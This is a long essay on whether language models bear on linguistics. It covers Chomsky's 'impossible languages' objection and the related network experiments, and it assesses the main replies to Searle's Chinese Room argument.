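Chomsky would still have objected to a network that learned English from as few words as a child hears. In *ChatGPT and human intelligence* (Chomsky and Mirfakhraie, 2023), an email interview, he called the enormous amount of text that language models need their minor flaw. Their major flaw, he said, is that they do just as well with languages that no child could acquire. He compared this to a physicist listing many things that happen and many that can't, without distinguishing between them.

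### The 2023 essay

Chomsky had made the same objection a month earlier in *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023), published in The New York Times on 8 March 2023. His co-authors were the linguist Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, then director of artificial intelligence at a technology company. The three accepted that ChatGPT could help with computer programming or suggest rhymes for light verse, but denied that it had anything to do with how people think and speak.

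Chomsky holds that universal grammar lets children learn any human language but prevents them from learning other conceivable kinds of language, and that a theory of language should explain where that boundary lies. He and his colleagues claimed that language models learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". If so, linguists can learn nothing from a model's success with English about what makes English a human language.

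In a 2022 discussion quoted in Milway's *A Response to Piantadosi (2023)*, Chomsky said this was worse than an ordinary failure. He thought engineers could improve a system that is too weak by adding parameters and text, but he saw no way to repair one that is too strong and does what it shouldn't do.

The essay's other main argument is that prediction is not explanation. Somebody holding an apple can predict that it will fall if she opens her hand. To explain the fall, she also has to say what would happen in other cases and why, including that any such object would fall and that this one would not have fallen without gravity. Chomsky and colleagues held that machine learning describes and predicts but does not explain.

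### Rules that count words

Suppose a language made sentences negative by putting "not" after the third word. "The cat is asleep" would become "The cat is not asleep", which is correct English. But "My neighbour's old cat is asleep" would become "My neighbour's old not cat is asleep". The rule is simple, yet linguists know of no human language that works like this. They call a language with such rules impossible. Chomsky explains their absence by arguing that the rules of grammar apply to phrases and ignore the order of words.

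Calling a language "impossible" assumes that children can't learn it. Perhaps that is why no language has rules that depend on counting words, or perhaps such rules are just no use to speakers. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence about learners, and Futrell and Mahowald point out that there is surprisingly little.

In the best-known experiment, Musso and colleagues (2003) had German speakers learn sentences in Italian and Japanese. Some sentences followed the languages' real rules, and others followed invented ones, such as placing the negative marker after the third meaningful unit of the sentence. The participants learned both kinds equally accurately, but brain scans showed activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus for the real rules and elsewhere for the invented ones. This region includes Broca's area, and many researchers link it to grammar.

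Andrea Moro, one of Musso's co-authors, takes this as evidence that the brain itself distinguishes possible languages from impossible ones. Futrell and Mahowald are unconvinced because the study had few participants, all of whom already spoke a language built on phrases, and because researchers still disagree about where the brain handles grammar. The difference in brain activity might only reflect a lack of practice with counting rules.

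The equal accuracy is awkward for the essay because, judged only by their scores, the German speakers also learned possible and impossible languages with equal facility. Chomsky's claim therefore has to be about how people learn, and he said in the interview that people can't acquire impossible languages "in the manner of children (if at all)". Milway makes the same point, citing Smith and Tsimpli's finding that people treat impossible languages as puzzles. But then a network's high score cannot show that it lacks the human limits, because adults get high scores too.

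Smith and colleagues had earlier taught invented languages to four linguistics students and to a man with an extraordinary gift for languages who lived in a mental health facility. The man seems to have learned a strange word order and a strange kind of agreement, but not a rule that placed an emphatic marker by counting words. The result is intriguing, but it comes from one very unusual person, and it would be unethical to raise children on an impossible language to see what they would do.

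### Teaching impossible languages to networks

But researchers can do this to a network. Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* describes how the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and the computational linguist Jeff Mitchell made three impossible languages in 2020 by altering English text. They trained one copy of a network on each language and another on ordinary English. The three copies trained on impossible languages were nearly as accurate on grammar tests as the copy trained on English. The online version of the Times essay linked to this study.

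That network was of an older type than the transformers behind ChatGPT. In 2023 Julie Kallini, a new graduate student at Stanford, decided to repeat the test with transformers. Many of her fellow students bet that a transformer could learn anything. She and four colleagues, who included Futrell and Mahowald, made a dozen impossible languages from English text and trained small networks modelled on GPT-2. Here is how some of the rules would change "The dog runs home to its bed at night":

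| Language | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | Put the words in any order | bed the at runs its night dog to home |
| Swap in threes | Swap the second and third word of every three | The runs dog home its to bed night at |
| Full reverse | Reverse the sentence | night at bed its to home runs dog The |
| Partial reverse | Split the sentence at a random point and reverse the second part | The dog runs home night at bed its to |
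| Word hop | Replace the verb's ending with a marker four words later | The dog run home to its bed # at night |

The partial reverse language comes from the 2020 study. All the languages except the random shuffle contain the same information as English in a technical sense, so they would be no harder for a perfect predictor.

According to Quanta Magazine, the network trained on English learned much faster than the others and predicted words better at the end, with one exception. The network trained on word hop did about as well overall, which is unsurprising because most words in that language are where English would put them. But when Kallini and colleagues tested the marker itself, the word hop network did clearly worse on it than the English network did on ordinary verb endings. So the claim that all language models learn all languages equally well is false.

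The researchers also proposed a reason, which they call information locality. In human languages, words that help predict each other tend to stand close together. English speakers say "big brown box" and find "brown big box" odd, and Futrell and Mahowald suggest that this is because "brown" and "box" predict each other well. Many of the impossible languages pull such words apart, and a network trained to predict the next word does better when useful clues are nearby. They think people probably share this bias.

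### Whether these were the right languages

Bowers and Mitchell, who also wrote the 2020 study, were not persuaded. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), they point out that Kallini's networks learned several impossible languages, including partial reverse, almost as easily as English. The hardest language was the random shuffle, which has no word order to learn. Another hard one shuffled each sentence in a fixed way that depended on its length, so a network had to learn a separate word order for every length, which would be harder for any learner.

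Bowers and Mitchell add that every learner must do badly on some kinds of data, so finding a few languages that a network learns poorly proves little, while finding impossible languages that it learns well shows that it lacks the human limits. This criticism is fair for the shuffled languages but not for word hop, which is neither random nor complicated. Their argument also assumes that people could not learn the same languages equally well, and Musso's results are a reason to be careful about that assumption.

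Word hop has a different problem because it differs from English in two ways. The marker is separated from the verb, and its position depends on counting. The networks might have trouble only with the separation. Tim Hunter, a linguist at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed a better test than most of those researchers have run. It would compare word hop with another artificial language that is more like real ones but that he suspects would be harder for networks. That language might, for example, put the marker after the verb's object, however many words the object has. If networks learned word hop more easily, their difficulties would not match the boundary between possible and impossible human languages.

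Later experiments support both sides. Luo, Ramscar and Love reported in 2024 that language models do equally well on forward and backward scientific text. In 2025 Ziv and colleagues found that models learned partly reversed languages without trouble. Wilcox and three colleagues studied several human languages and found that networks had difficulty with random shuffles but, as Bowers and Mitchell note, easily learned several other impossible languages. Xu and colleagues tested languages that were unlikely rather than impossible, and got mixed results that they thought might come partly from errors in their altered text. Futrell and Mahowald cite the 2020 study and most of these later ones as support for their own view.

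Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, trained small GPT-2 models and LSTMs on English, on reversed English, and on a version of English in which the position of the negative word depended on whether the sentence had an odd or even number of words. The GPT-2 models did worse on both altered languages than on English, and the difference was statistically significant. The LSTMs did about equally well on all three.

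This helps to explain why the 2020 study and Kallini's disagreed, since the older study did not use transformers. The odd-or-even rule also matches a known weakness of transformers, which have trouble learning functions whose answer flips whenever one item of the input changes. Adding one word to a sentence changes whether its word count is odd or even. People have trouble with such functions too, which Futrell and Mahowald illustrate by asking what it means to say that someone is "not not not not not not" wearing a tie. But the result for reversed English conflicts with what Luo and colleagues found, and nobody has yet explained the difference.

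Futrell and Mahowald also reply that the formal grammars Chomsky's followers use can generate the strings of many impossible languages. It isn't clear how these grammars would rule out a language that forms questions by moving the first "is". Chomsky can answer that his theory limits how the mind builds sentences, not just which strings it can produce. But then the limit comes from extra assumptions about the mind, and a researcher could add assumptions about learning to a network in the same way.

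If networks have human-like biases, they should also do well on patterns found in real languages, but most of the evidence for this comes from English. Bjarki Ármannsson and colleagues tested models on a common kind of Icelandic gender agreement. Native speakers accepted 99% of the correct sentences and 0.3% of the incorrect ones. The best model reached 57% accuracy, and almost all the others did worse than chance. Icelandic children know the pattern after hearing perhaps 20 million words, whereas the largest collection of Icelandic text online has about 2.6 billion. In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Ármannsson and colleagues complain that researchers compare impossible languages with "real English text" and then draw conclusions about human language in general. They are right, and failure on a real language damages the claim of human-like biases at least as much as success on an impossible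 one.

### John is too stubborn to talk to

Chomsky and colleagues also thought a program might misinterpret "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can reason with John. The program might learn from pairs like "John ate an apple" and "John ate" that a missing object stands for something or other. By analogy with "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", it would then take the sentence to mean that John is so stubborn that he won't talk to someone or other.

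The essay quotes a long conversation with ChatGPT on another subject but reports no test of this sentence. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was on leave to work at OpenAI, tried it within two days and wrote in *The False Promise of Chomskyism* that ChatGPT seemed to identify correctly from the context whether the words were a whole sentence or a fragment. His one informal trial did not quite test the misreading that the essay predicted, but Chomsky and his co-authors could have done as much in a minute.

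The reasoning behind the prediction is also weak. Chomsky and colleagues expected the mistake because the programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax". Hardly any English speakers can explain this rule either, and Chomsky holds that they follow it unconsciously. The statistics of English also favour the correct reading. People often say that soup is too hot to eat or a box too heavy to lift, and the missing object of "eat" or "lift" is the soup or the box.

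Current models are unlikely to make the mistake. GPT-5.4 did very well on POSH-Bench, although that benchmark tests whether a model can identify the grammatical sentence, not whether it can interpret it. Chatbots can also give the textbook explanation of such sentences when asked, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because linguists have published the explanation many times.

Chomsky and colleagues had two more complaints. One was that machine learning systems can learn both that the earth is flat and that it is round. Aaronson asked how it could be otherwise if somebody trains them on false text, and people have learned both too. The other was that ChatGPT is amoral. When Watumull asked it whether making Mars habitable would be moral, it summarised both sides and said that as an AI it had no personal perspective. Aaronson replied that OpenAI had trained it to avoid taking sides because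 it is a consumer product. He was working for OpenAI at the time, but the explanation is plausible, and a company's decision about a product is poor evidence of what the technology can't do.

### Proofs

The essay's broadest prediction has held up worst. Chomsky and colleagues wrote that programs like ChatGPT lack the most important capacity of any intelligence, the capacity to say what is not the case and what could and could not be the case. They added that true intelligence shows in the ability to "think and express improbable but insightful things".

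In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answers to many optimisation problems. According to Aaronson's post that month, "The Mathocalypse", Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

On 2 December, Anthropic posted a proof by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, according to the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every operation of a broad class, on a space with infinitely many dimensions, must keep some smaller part of the space within itself, as rotating a ball maps its axis onto itself. Claude constructed an operation that keeps no such part, so the answer is no.

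That is a discovery about what is possible. Computer proof checkers have accepted formal versions of both proofs, so nobody has to rely on fluent text as evidence that they are correct.

Chomsky and colleagues also misapplied a point from the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who wrote that scientists look for powerful and highly improbable theories. They contrasted this with machines that deal in probabilities. But a language model assigns probabilities to words, and a sentence stating an improbable theory can consist of words that are very probable in context. For example, "space" is a very probable word after "Einstein's theory is that mass bends".

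A defender of the essay could say that the systems of 2026 differ from the ChatGPT of 2023. Futrell and Mahowald attribute recent gains in reasoning to methods that go beyond next-word prediction, such as training on feedback and letting a model do more computation before it answers. This is a reasonable point, but the essay was about machine learning in general, which includes these methods. A better defence is that a proof can show that something is true without explaining why, though a new construction often does both.

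The proofs count against Chomsky's claims about intelligence but not his claims about grammar, including the argument about impossible languages. A system could prove any number of theorems and still learn languages in a way that has nothing to do with how children learn them.

### Whether a working model is a theory

While Chomsky was dismissing language models, Piantadosi argued in a 2023 paper that they refute Chomsky's whole approach to language. His main evidence was that the models learn grammar without built-in principles. He also argued that they are themselves theories of language. Linguists ask, for instance, why children never say "The dog is believed is hungry". Piantadosi answers that the best theory a model finds for the sentences it sees doesn't allow that string, so no innate constraint is needed.

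Milway objected first to the title, because only claims can be refuted, and an approach is not a claim. He also argued that Chomsky never denied that a statistical model could do what ChatGPT does, and that Chomsky had long expected such models, given enough data and computing power, to predict better than any scientific theory. This is too generous to Chomsky, who wrongly said in 1957 that any statistical model would have to treat the two strings about green ideas as equally remote from English.

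*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, by Jordan Kodner and two colleagues, is the more substantial reply. It argues that a network and a person can produce matching sentences in different ways, just as two clocks can look the same and keep the same time though only one is digital. It also gives independent reasons for thinking that networks and people do produce sentences differently. For example, networks need far more text than people do, and a language model can keep thousands of words exactly available at once, which a person can't.

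Piantadosi compared language models to the simulations scientists use to predict hurricanes. Milway answered that physicists first had to work out the equations in those simulations, and that nobody thinks the simulations have replaced physics. Kodner and colleagues use the example of three bodies that attract one another by gravity. No general formula exists for their motion, and neural networks can predict it quickly, but the networks don't explain what gravity is.

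They also say that a theory of language can predict which rules no language will have, and that a network trained on English can't. For example, if the verb agrees with its subject because of how phrases are built, then no language should make the verb agree with whatever noun comes third in the sentence. Linguists can check this prediction in languages they have never studied before.

Kodner and colleagues are right that a list of billions of weights isn't a theory. But researchers can get predictions about other languages by training networks on them, as Kallini and colleagues did. Information locality is a hypothesis about why languages are the way they are, and linguists can test it on languages that no network has seen. In that case, the hypothesis is the explanation, and the network is a tool that helped people find it.

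Fox and Katzir raised a different objection in 2024. They argued that people have an error-free competence underlying their mistakes in agreement, whereas a network has only its performance. Futrell and Mahowald answer that nobody observes competence in people either. Linguists infer it from what people say and which sentences they accept, and they could make the same inference about a network. This seems right, though it leaves open whether the inference would be justified in any particular case.

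### The 2026 exchange

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Futrell and Mahowald's article with a set of commentaries, which together form the fullest debate on the subject so far. Futrell and Mahowald open with a claim they reject, that neural networks are only as relevant to linguistics as submarine engineering is to the study of fish.

Their answer relies on an idea from Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins. An easy problem has many solutions. Programmers know scores of ways to sort a list of numbers, for example. A solution to a hard problem must meet many demands at once, so there may be only a few, and two very different systems are likely to arrive at similar ones. Cao and Yamins use vision as an example. In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel discovered cells in the early stages of visual processing that respond to edges. In 2014 Yamins and colleagues found that a network built to recognise objects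 in photographs had developed edge detectors in its early layers, and that its later layers resembled later stages of vision in monkeys and other primates.

Futrell and Mahowald expect something similar for language, though they say the evidence is less clear than in vision. They also note that physicists arrived at the concept of entropy through engineers' attempts to understand steam engines, which theorists of the day had neglected.

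Johan Bolhuis, Moro and two colleagues reject all of this and call language models useless for linguistics. One reason they give is that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single data centre in Memphis reportedly needed 70 million watts for its 100,000 chips. That difference is mostly about hardware. Their better argument is that children go through stages in which they use structures that the adults around them don't, and that language models show nothing comparable.

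A commentary by Bastian Bunzeck and colleagues shows how children and models differ more clearly than general complaints about prediction do. Children learning Finnish and Polish hear "you" forms of verbs very often, yet they use "I" forms earlier and more accurately. A computer model trained on the same kind of speech learned the more frequent "you" forms first. Children talk about themselves because they want things, and a model that only tracks frequency has no such motive.

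Jennifer Culbertson, Simon Kirby and Kenny Smith agree with much of the article but doubt that learning alone can explain why languages are as they are. In their experiments, people learn a miniature language and then reproduce it for the next person to learn, through several simulated generations. If nobody uses the language to communicate, it becomes very easy to learn but useless for telling things apart. If the participants have to communicate with it, it develops structure like that of real languages. The researchers see a parallel in models trained on other models' text, which degenerates from one generation to the next.

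This challenges Chomsky as well as Futrell and Mahowald. If communication shapes languages, some languages that children could learn may not exist because they would serve speakers badly. A language with a rule that counts words might be one of them.

Marianne de Heer Kloots and colleagues want linguists to make more use of neural networks trained on recorded speech. Writing leaves out intonation, for example, so a reader can't tell whether "Do you like coffee or tea?" is a yes/no question or a choice. Networks trained on less than 1,000 hours of speech learn some of the sound patterns of words without anyone giving them the categories.

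Luca Capone and Alessandro Lenci offer the compromise that seems most useful. Linguists should develop their theories independently and then use language models to test them, as physicists use experiments. But engineers learned about flight from aeroplanes because aeroplanes really fly, and on Capone and Lenci's view, what linguists can learn from a model likewise depends on whether its words mean anything. They define language as a system that connects forms with meanings, and they think language models produce only the forms, with whatever meaning the patterns among words carry.

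## Whether the Chinese Room argument survives its replies

Most people who reject the Chinese Room argument agree that the man in the room understands no Chinese, but deny that this settles anything about the program he is running. Searle presented the argument to artificial intelligence researchers before publishing it, and he answered six of their objections in the 1980 paper. Much of the later criticism develops one of the six.

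### The systems reply

The most common objection is that the man is only one part of a system, which also includes the rules, the stock of Chinese symbols and the scratch paper. He does the job of a computer's central processor. The whole system might understand Chinese even if the processor alone does not.

Searle answered that the man could memorise everything, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know which Chinese word means "hamburger". Searle inferred that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, because it "is just a part of him".

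That inference is unsafe, because a part of a person can do things that the person can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the philosopher Jack Copeland's example of people catching a cricket ball, who rely on parts of the brain that solve difficult equations, though they may be hopeless at mathematics. David Cole and Ned Block, also philosophers, compare the man who has memorised the program to someone with multiple personalities. If one personality spoke only English and another only Chinese, we could conclude nothing about the Chinese speaker from the English speaker's ignorance.

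Cole supports this with the questions the room would have to answer. Schank's program dealt only with restaurants, but one that could pass for a Chinese speaker would also have to answer "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not give Searle's height or breakfast, and his memories and opinions would not affect them. A single program might even produce answers in both Chinese and Korean, with a different life story in each language and answers in each denying any knowledge of the other. Cole concludes that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than Searle.

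Cole has shown that the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't settle whether some other mind in the room understands it, but he hasn't shown that there is another mind. A novelist can write letters from two characters who have different heights and eat different breakfasts, even though neither character understands anything.

John Haugeland makes the related criticism that Searle asks what it would be like to carry out by hand the operations that supposedly produce another mind, but the answer tells him only what it is like to be the person carrying them out. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, also sided with the systems reply in McCarthy (1990), *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*. Language Log's *Searle's "Chinese room" and the enigma of understanding* (2024) quotes his objection from elsewhere that Searle confuses the mental qualities of one process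 with those of a second process that the first is interpreting, or running step by step. For example, a laptop can run a program that imitates an old games console, and the imitation console can crash while the laptop keeps running normally.

Searle rejected the idea of a second mind. The part of the man that understands English, he argued, knows that the stories are about restaurants and hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He saw no reason to credit the Chinese part with understanding except that it gives the right answers. Whether right answers are enough was the point in dispute, so he accused his critics of begging the question.

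Searle is right that nobody has shown there is a second mind. But when he describes what the Chinese part knows, he describes only what the man knows about the symbols, and his critics had already granted that the man knows nothing more. Neither side has proved its case. This is worse for Searle than for his critics, because he claimed to have a "simple and decisive refutation" of strong AI, which would have to show that running the program produces no understanding anywhere.

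Searle also objected that the systems reply implies that stomachs and livers have minds, since a stomach can be described as processing information. His critics aren't committed to that, because they credit understanding only to systems that run the right program, and a stomach can't answer questions.

The best defence of Searle comes from Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal that published the 1980 paper and at first thought the paper trivial. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, restates Searle's target as computationalism, the theory that mental states are just computational states. On this theory the hardware makes no difference, so if one thing that runs a program understands Chinese, everything that runs it does. Normally nobody can look into another mind, but computationalism allows an exception, because anyone who runs the machine's program would be in the machine's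 mental state. Harnad calls this exception "Searle's Periscope". Searle runs the program, finds no understanding of Chinese in himself, and can conclude that the machine has none.

Harnad thinks it far-fetched that memorising meaningless symbols would create a second person in the man's head. He admits that the argument is therefore not a proof, but considers its conclusion the only plausible prediction from what people know.

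That seems fair for a program like Schank's. It is less convincing for one the size of a language model, because nobody has experience of what would go on in a head that had memorised billions of weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian Kaernbach reported negative results in 2005 from an experimental test of the second-mind theory. But no volunteer could carry out a program that holds a fluent conversation, so an experiment of this kind can't settle much.

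### Water pipes and a gymnasium

Other critics concede that the program in the room understands nothing, but propose one that copies every nerve firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker as she reads a story and answers questions about it. If her brain understands the story, it is hard to see why the program would not.

Searle found this reply odd coming from a supporter of strong AI, since the appeal of strong AI was that it could explain the mind without studying the brain. He then imagined the man operating a set of water pipes instead of handling symbols. Each connection in the pipes corresponds to a synapse, a junction between nerve cells, and the program tells the man which valves to open. When he has opened the right ones, the Chinese answer comes out at the far end. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argued that the pipes copy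 the pattern of nerve firings but not the brain's power to cause understanding.

In the original story, Searle could appeal to what he himself would be aware of. Nobody knows what it is like to be a set of pipes, if it is like anything, so here he relies on the impression that plumbing can't understand. A brain would give the same impression. In the eighteenth century the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking machine until people could walk into it as into a mill. They would see parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a thought. Visitors to an enlarged brain would see squirts of chemicals, yet brains do understand. Searle added that the man could imagine the pipes instead of operating them, but that only brings back the question of whether he would then have a second mind.

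Searle's answer to neural networks, the gymnasium full of people, has the same difficulty. Block had described a larger version in 1978, in which the whole population of China phone one another in the same pattern as a brain's neurons fire. In *Could a Machine Think?*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) reply that no neuron understands English although a whole brain does, so it doesn't matter that nobody in the gymnasium understands Chinese. They also calculate how many people it would take to simulate a brain this way. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 connections each, so one person for each neuron and each connection comes to at least 10¹⁴ people, the populations of over 10,000 Earths. The Churchlands think that if somebody did assemble them, the natural assumption would be that they formed a slow and oddly made brain that could think.

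Cole uses the intuition against Searle by applying it to the brain. He imagines that each of his own neurons is conscious and knows what it is doing when its neighbours squirt chemicals at it. The neurons would find it incredible that together they produce somebody who understands English.

Searle allowed that a big enough crowd might have mental features that its members lack, but said this would have nothing to do with computation. He argued that one man could do all the crowd's computing himself, so if computing were enough for understanding, he would understand too. This works against anyone who thinks understanding depends on the crowd working in parallel. It doesn't help against the systems reply, because it again assumes that if the man doesn't understand, neither does the system.

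The Churchlands' view is closer to Searle's than their dispute suggests. They agreed that the Chinese Room understands nothing, and they too rejected the Turing test. They had more hope for machines built more like brains. One of their examples was Carver Mead's artificial retina, a chip that processes real light as an eye does. Searle never denied that a machine made of other materials might think. The Churchlands also held that networks escape his argument because they transform lists of numbers and don't follow rules for manipulating symbols. This reply fails for a language model that runs on ordinary digital chips, because the man in the room could do the same arithmetic with a pencil.

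Copeland bases a neater objection on Searle's own distinction between simulating something and duplicating it. A simulated fire burns nothing, but we can't conclude from this that real fires burn nothing. Likewise, if the people in the gymnasium merely simulate a brain-like network, we can't conclude from their failure to understand Chinese that the network doesn't understand it. Copeland says Searle makes this mistake when he extends his argument from programs like Schank's to networks. The objection works for brains and for networks built as physical devices, but not for a network that exists as a program on a computer, since the man with the instructions runs the same program.

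### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, suggested a more troubling case in 1980. Surgeons replace the cells of someone's brain with chips, one by one, and each chip responds to its inputs just as the old cell did. Pylyshyn wrote that the patient would go on talking as before but, on Searle's view, would eventually stop meaning anything by the words.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects neuron replacement with the Chinese Room by imagining Otto, who has a disease that destroys his neurons. When the first one fails, surgeons place an artificial neuron beside it and link it by radio to the room where Searle works. If Otto's other neurons stimulate the artificial one, a light goes on in the room. Searle consults his program and works some switches, and the artificial neuron releases the chemicals that the old one would have released. As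 the disease spreads, Searle operates more and more of Otto's brain, and eventually all of it. Nobody who knows Otto notices any difference, and the question is whether Otto himself would.

Otto's understanding might disappear with one particular neuron, but it is hard to believe that a single cell could matter so much. It might fade, but then Otto could never mention it, since his muscles would get the same signals as before, and he would go on insisting that he understands every word. Or it might last, in which case Searle, by following a program, is maintaining an understanding that he knows nothing about. The philosopher David Chalmers uses cases like this to argue that minds depend on how a system works, not on what it is made of.

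If the replacements were chips that worked by themselves, a defender of Searle could say that Otto's understanding lasts because the chips happen to have the brain's causal powers. That is harder to say when a man with a rule book controls the new neurons. The defender would probably have to say that Otto's understanding fades. This is consistent, but it fits poorly with the original argument, because Searle expects everyone to believe the man in the room when he says he doesn't understand, yet now has to disbelieve Otto when he says he does. Searle can answer that what Otto is aware of matters, whatever he says. That may be true, but then nothing Otto says or does could reveal that he had stopped understanding.

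The case still doesn't prove that programs can understand. If a carpenter replaced a wooden chair with plastic, one splinter at a time, the result would still be a chair but would no longer be wooden. Chalmers has to show that understanding would survive the replacement, as being a chair does, and replacing the parts gradually doesn't guarantee that.

### Cameras and limbs

The robot reply is that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is, but one that controls a robot with a camera, arms and legs could find out. Searle answered that anyone who says this has already given up strong AI, because they have added causal relations with the world to the program. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Unknown to him, some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms. He has more symbols to process, but he still doesn't understand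 any of them.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed that running a program isn't enough for understanding, but he thought Searle had answered the robot reply badly. A man sitting in the robot's head may be the wrong kind of connection between camera and symbols, but it doesn't follow that every connection is wrong. In 1991 Fodor went further and claimed that a man who follows the steps isn't running the program, because he comes between each symbol and its effect. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of the criticisms he had received. Searle had a point, because computer scientists since Turing have assumed that a person with a pencil can carry out a program.

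The systems reply also applies to the robot. Asked in Chinese what it sees, the robot might say an old friend, while Searle, asked the same question in English over the phone, would describe the four walls of his room. If the robot caused damage, nobody could reasonably hold Searle responsible. So we can't reliably infer what the robot is aware of, if anything, from what Searle is aware of. Whether words must be connected to things to have meaning is a separate, large question. But the robot reply can't save strong AI, because supporters of the reply agree that a program alone doesn't understand.

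### Other minds and better machines

The other-minds reply is that people judge whether others understand by their behavior, so they should judge computers the same way. Searle answered that he was asking what people attribute to each other when they say that somebody understands, not how they know it. He said that understanding must be more than computation and its results, because these can exist without it. This answer takes for granted that there is no understanding in the Chinese Room.

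Searle conceded that if a robot behaved just like a person, people would find it irresistible to credit it with a mind. Once they learned that a formal program explained everything it did, he argued, they would regard it as an ingenious dummy. But a complete account of a person's nerve cells might also explain everything the person did without mentioning beliefs, and nobody would conclude that people are dummies. Searle can reply that everyone knows from their own case that brains produce understanding, which is a good reason to be sure about brains but doesn't settle whether programs can produce understanding too.

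The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a puzzle about evolution. If a creature without understanding could behave just as well as one with it, natural selection could not have favoured understanding. The puzzle is less serious than it looks, because selection also couldn't favour a heart over a plastic pump that worked equally well, yet hearts are useful. Understanding may likewise be how brains produce useful behaviour.

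According to the many-mansions reply, engineers will one day build devices with whatever causal powers a mind needs. Searle did not object to this, but he pointed out that it redefines artificial intelligence as anything artificial that produces a mind. He had set out to refute the more definite claim that the right program is enough to produce one.

### The luminous room

That leaves the premise that carries most of Searle's argument, that formal symbol manipulation is not by itself sufficient for mental contents. Churchland and Churchland say that it begs the question, because the whole research programme of classical artificial intelligence was a bet that the right manipulation would be sufficient. To show how weak such a premise can be, they invented an argument that someone might have used against the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who proposed in the 1860s that light consists of electromagnetic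 waves:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance, or brightness.
3. Forces by themselves are not sufficient for luminance.
4. So electricity and magnetism are not sufficient for light.

In support, the critic describes a man waving a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell, he is making electromagnetic waves, so the room should be luminous, but it is pitch-black.

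Maxwell was right all the same. The man does make electromagnetic waves, but his hand moves about 10¹⁵ times too slowly to make visible light. At one wave a second, each wave is about 300,000 kilometres long, while a wave of green light is about half a thousandth of a millimetre long. The Churchlands conclude that the Chinese Room might similarly seem to contain no understanding because people don't know enough about understanding to recognise it in an unfamiliar form.

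Searle replied that the cases differ because electromagnetic waves have physical effects that let physicists explain light, while zeros and ones, considered as symbols, have no physical powers for research to discover. The comparison works if the Churchlands mean the physics of the computer that runs the program, but supporters of strong AI hold that the physics doesn't matter.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that symbols resemble magnets, but the Churchlands' objection doesn't depend on that resemblance. Their argument has the same form as Searle's and an equally vivid scene, but its conclusion is false, so Searle can't rest his premise on how the room looks. This gives no reason to think the premise false, however. Physicists could point to detailed parallels between light and electromagnetic waves, and nobody has found such exact parallels between symbols and understanding.

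Several critics object that the room works too slowly. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that Searle has slowed the computation down so much that people no longer recognise it as understanding. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks that speed is essential to intelligence, since an animal that works out its situation too slowly will die. This is the weakest of the objections, because the existence of aliens who thought a thousand times faster than people would not show that people fail to understand their own languages.

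Dennett has a better objection, which is that readers don't really imagine what Searle asks them to. He called the Chinese Room an "intuition pump", a story that produces a conviction without much of an argument. Readers picture a man with a rule book, but a program that could talk sensibly about anything would need vast knowledge of the world and would have to apply the relevant part to each sentence. When they decide that nothing in the room understands, they are thinking of a much simpler program. Searle could reply that adding more rules of the same kind never turns shapes into meanings, but that is his premise again, so it needs some support besides the story.

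### Where the argument equivocates

Chalmers parodies Searle's numbered argument with a cake. In his version, recipes are formal because they consist of strings of symbols, cakes are crumbly, and symbols are not sufficient for crumbliness, so carrying out a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The premises look fine, but the conclusion is absurd. A printed recipe isn't crumbly, but a cook who carries it out uses flour, butter and heat to make a cake that is.

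"Program" can mean two things. A printed program in a drawer is a text, and it can't add two numbers. A running program is a physical process in which millions of transistors change state and make others change. Searle's premises look different depending on which he means.

| Step | "Program" means a text | "Program" means a running process |
|---|---|---|
| Programs are formal | True | True of the rules that describe the process, but the process is physical and has effects |
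| Formal symbol manipulation is not sufficient for mental contents | True, since a text in a drawer does nothing | This is the point in dispute |
| So programs are not sufficient for minds | True, and nobody ever doubted it | This is what Searle needs to prove |

Searle's argument equivocates if his premise is certain only when "program" means the program's text, but his conclusion is about the running process. He did something like this in 1990, when he called the premise a logical truth and concluded that no computer thinks merely by running a program. If he means the running process throughout, the argument is valid, but the premise is no longer a logical truth.

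A defender of Searle still has a good answer to the parody. A recipe specifies its ingredients, and a cook who uses sand won't get a cake, whereas a program doesn't specify what it runs on. According to Searle, it could run on old beer cans strung together with wires and powered by windmills. Anything that silicon can do and beer cans can't is due to the silicon, not the program. Searle said in 1980 that the machines running a program have in common only the power to go from each step to the next, and he thought this power far too slight to produce understanding.

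This is the strongest form of Searle's case, but it isn't conclusive, because some things, such as adding up a bill, depend only on the pattern of steps. Chalmers calls such a property an organisational invariant. Crumbliness isn't one, since it depends on the ingredients. If understanding is an organisational invariant, Searle's premise is false. His only real evidence that it isn't is the man who runs the program without understanding Chinese, and critics can answer that the man is the wrong place to look for understanding.

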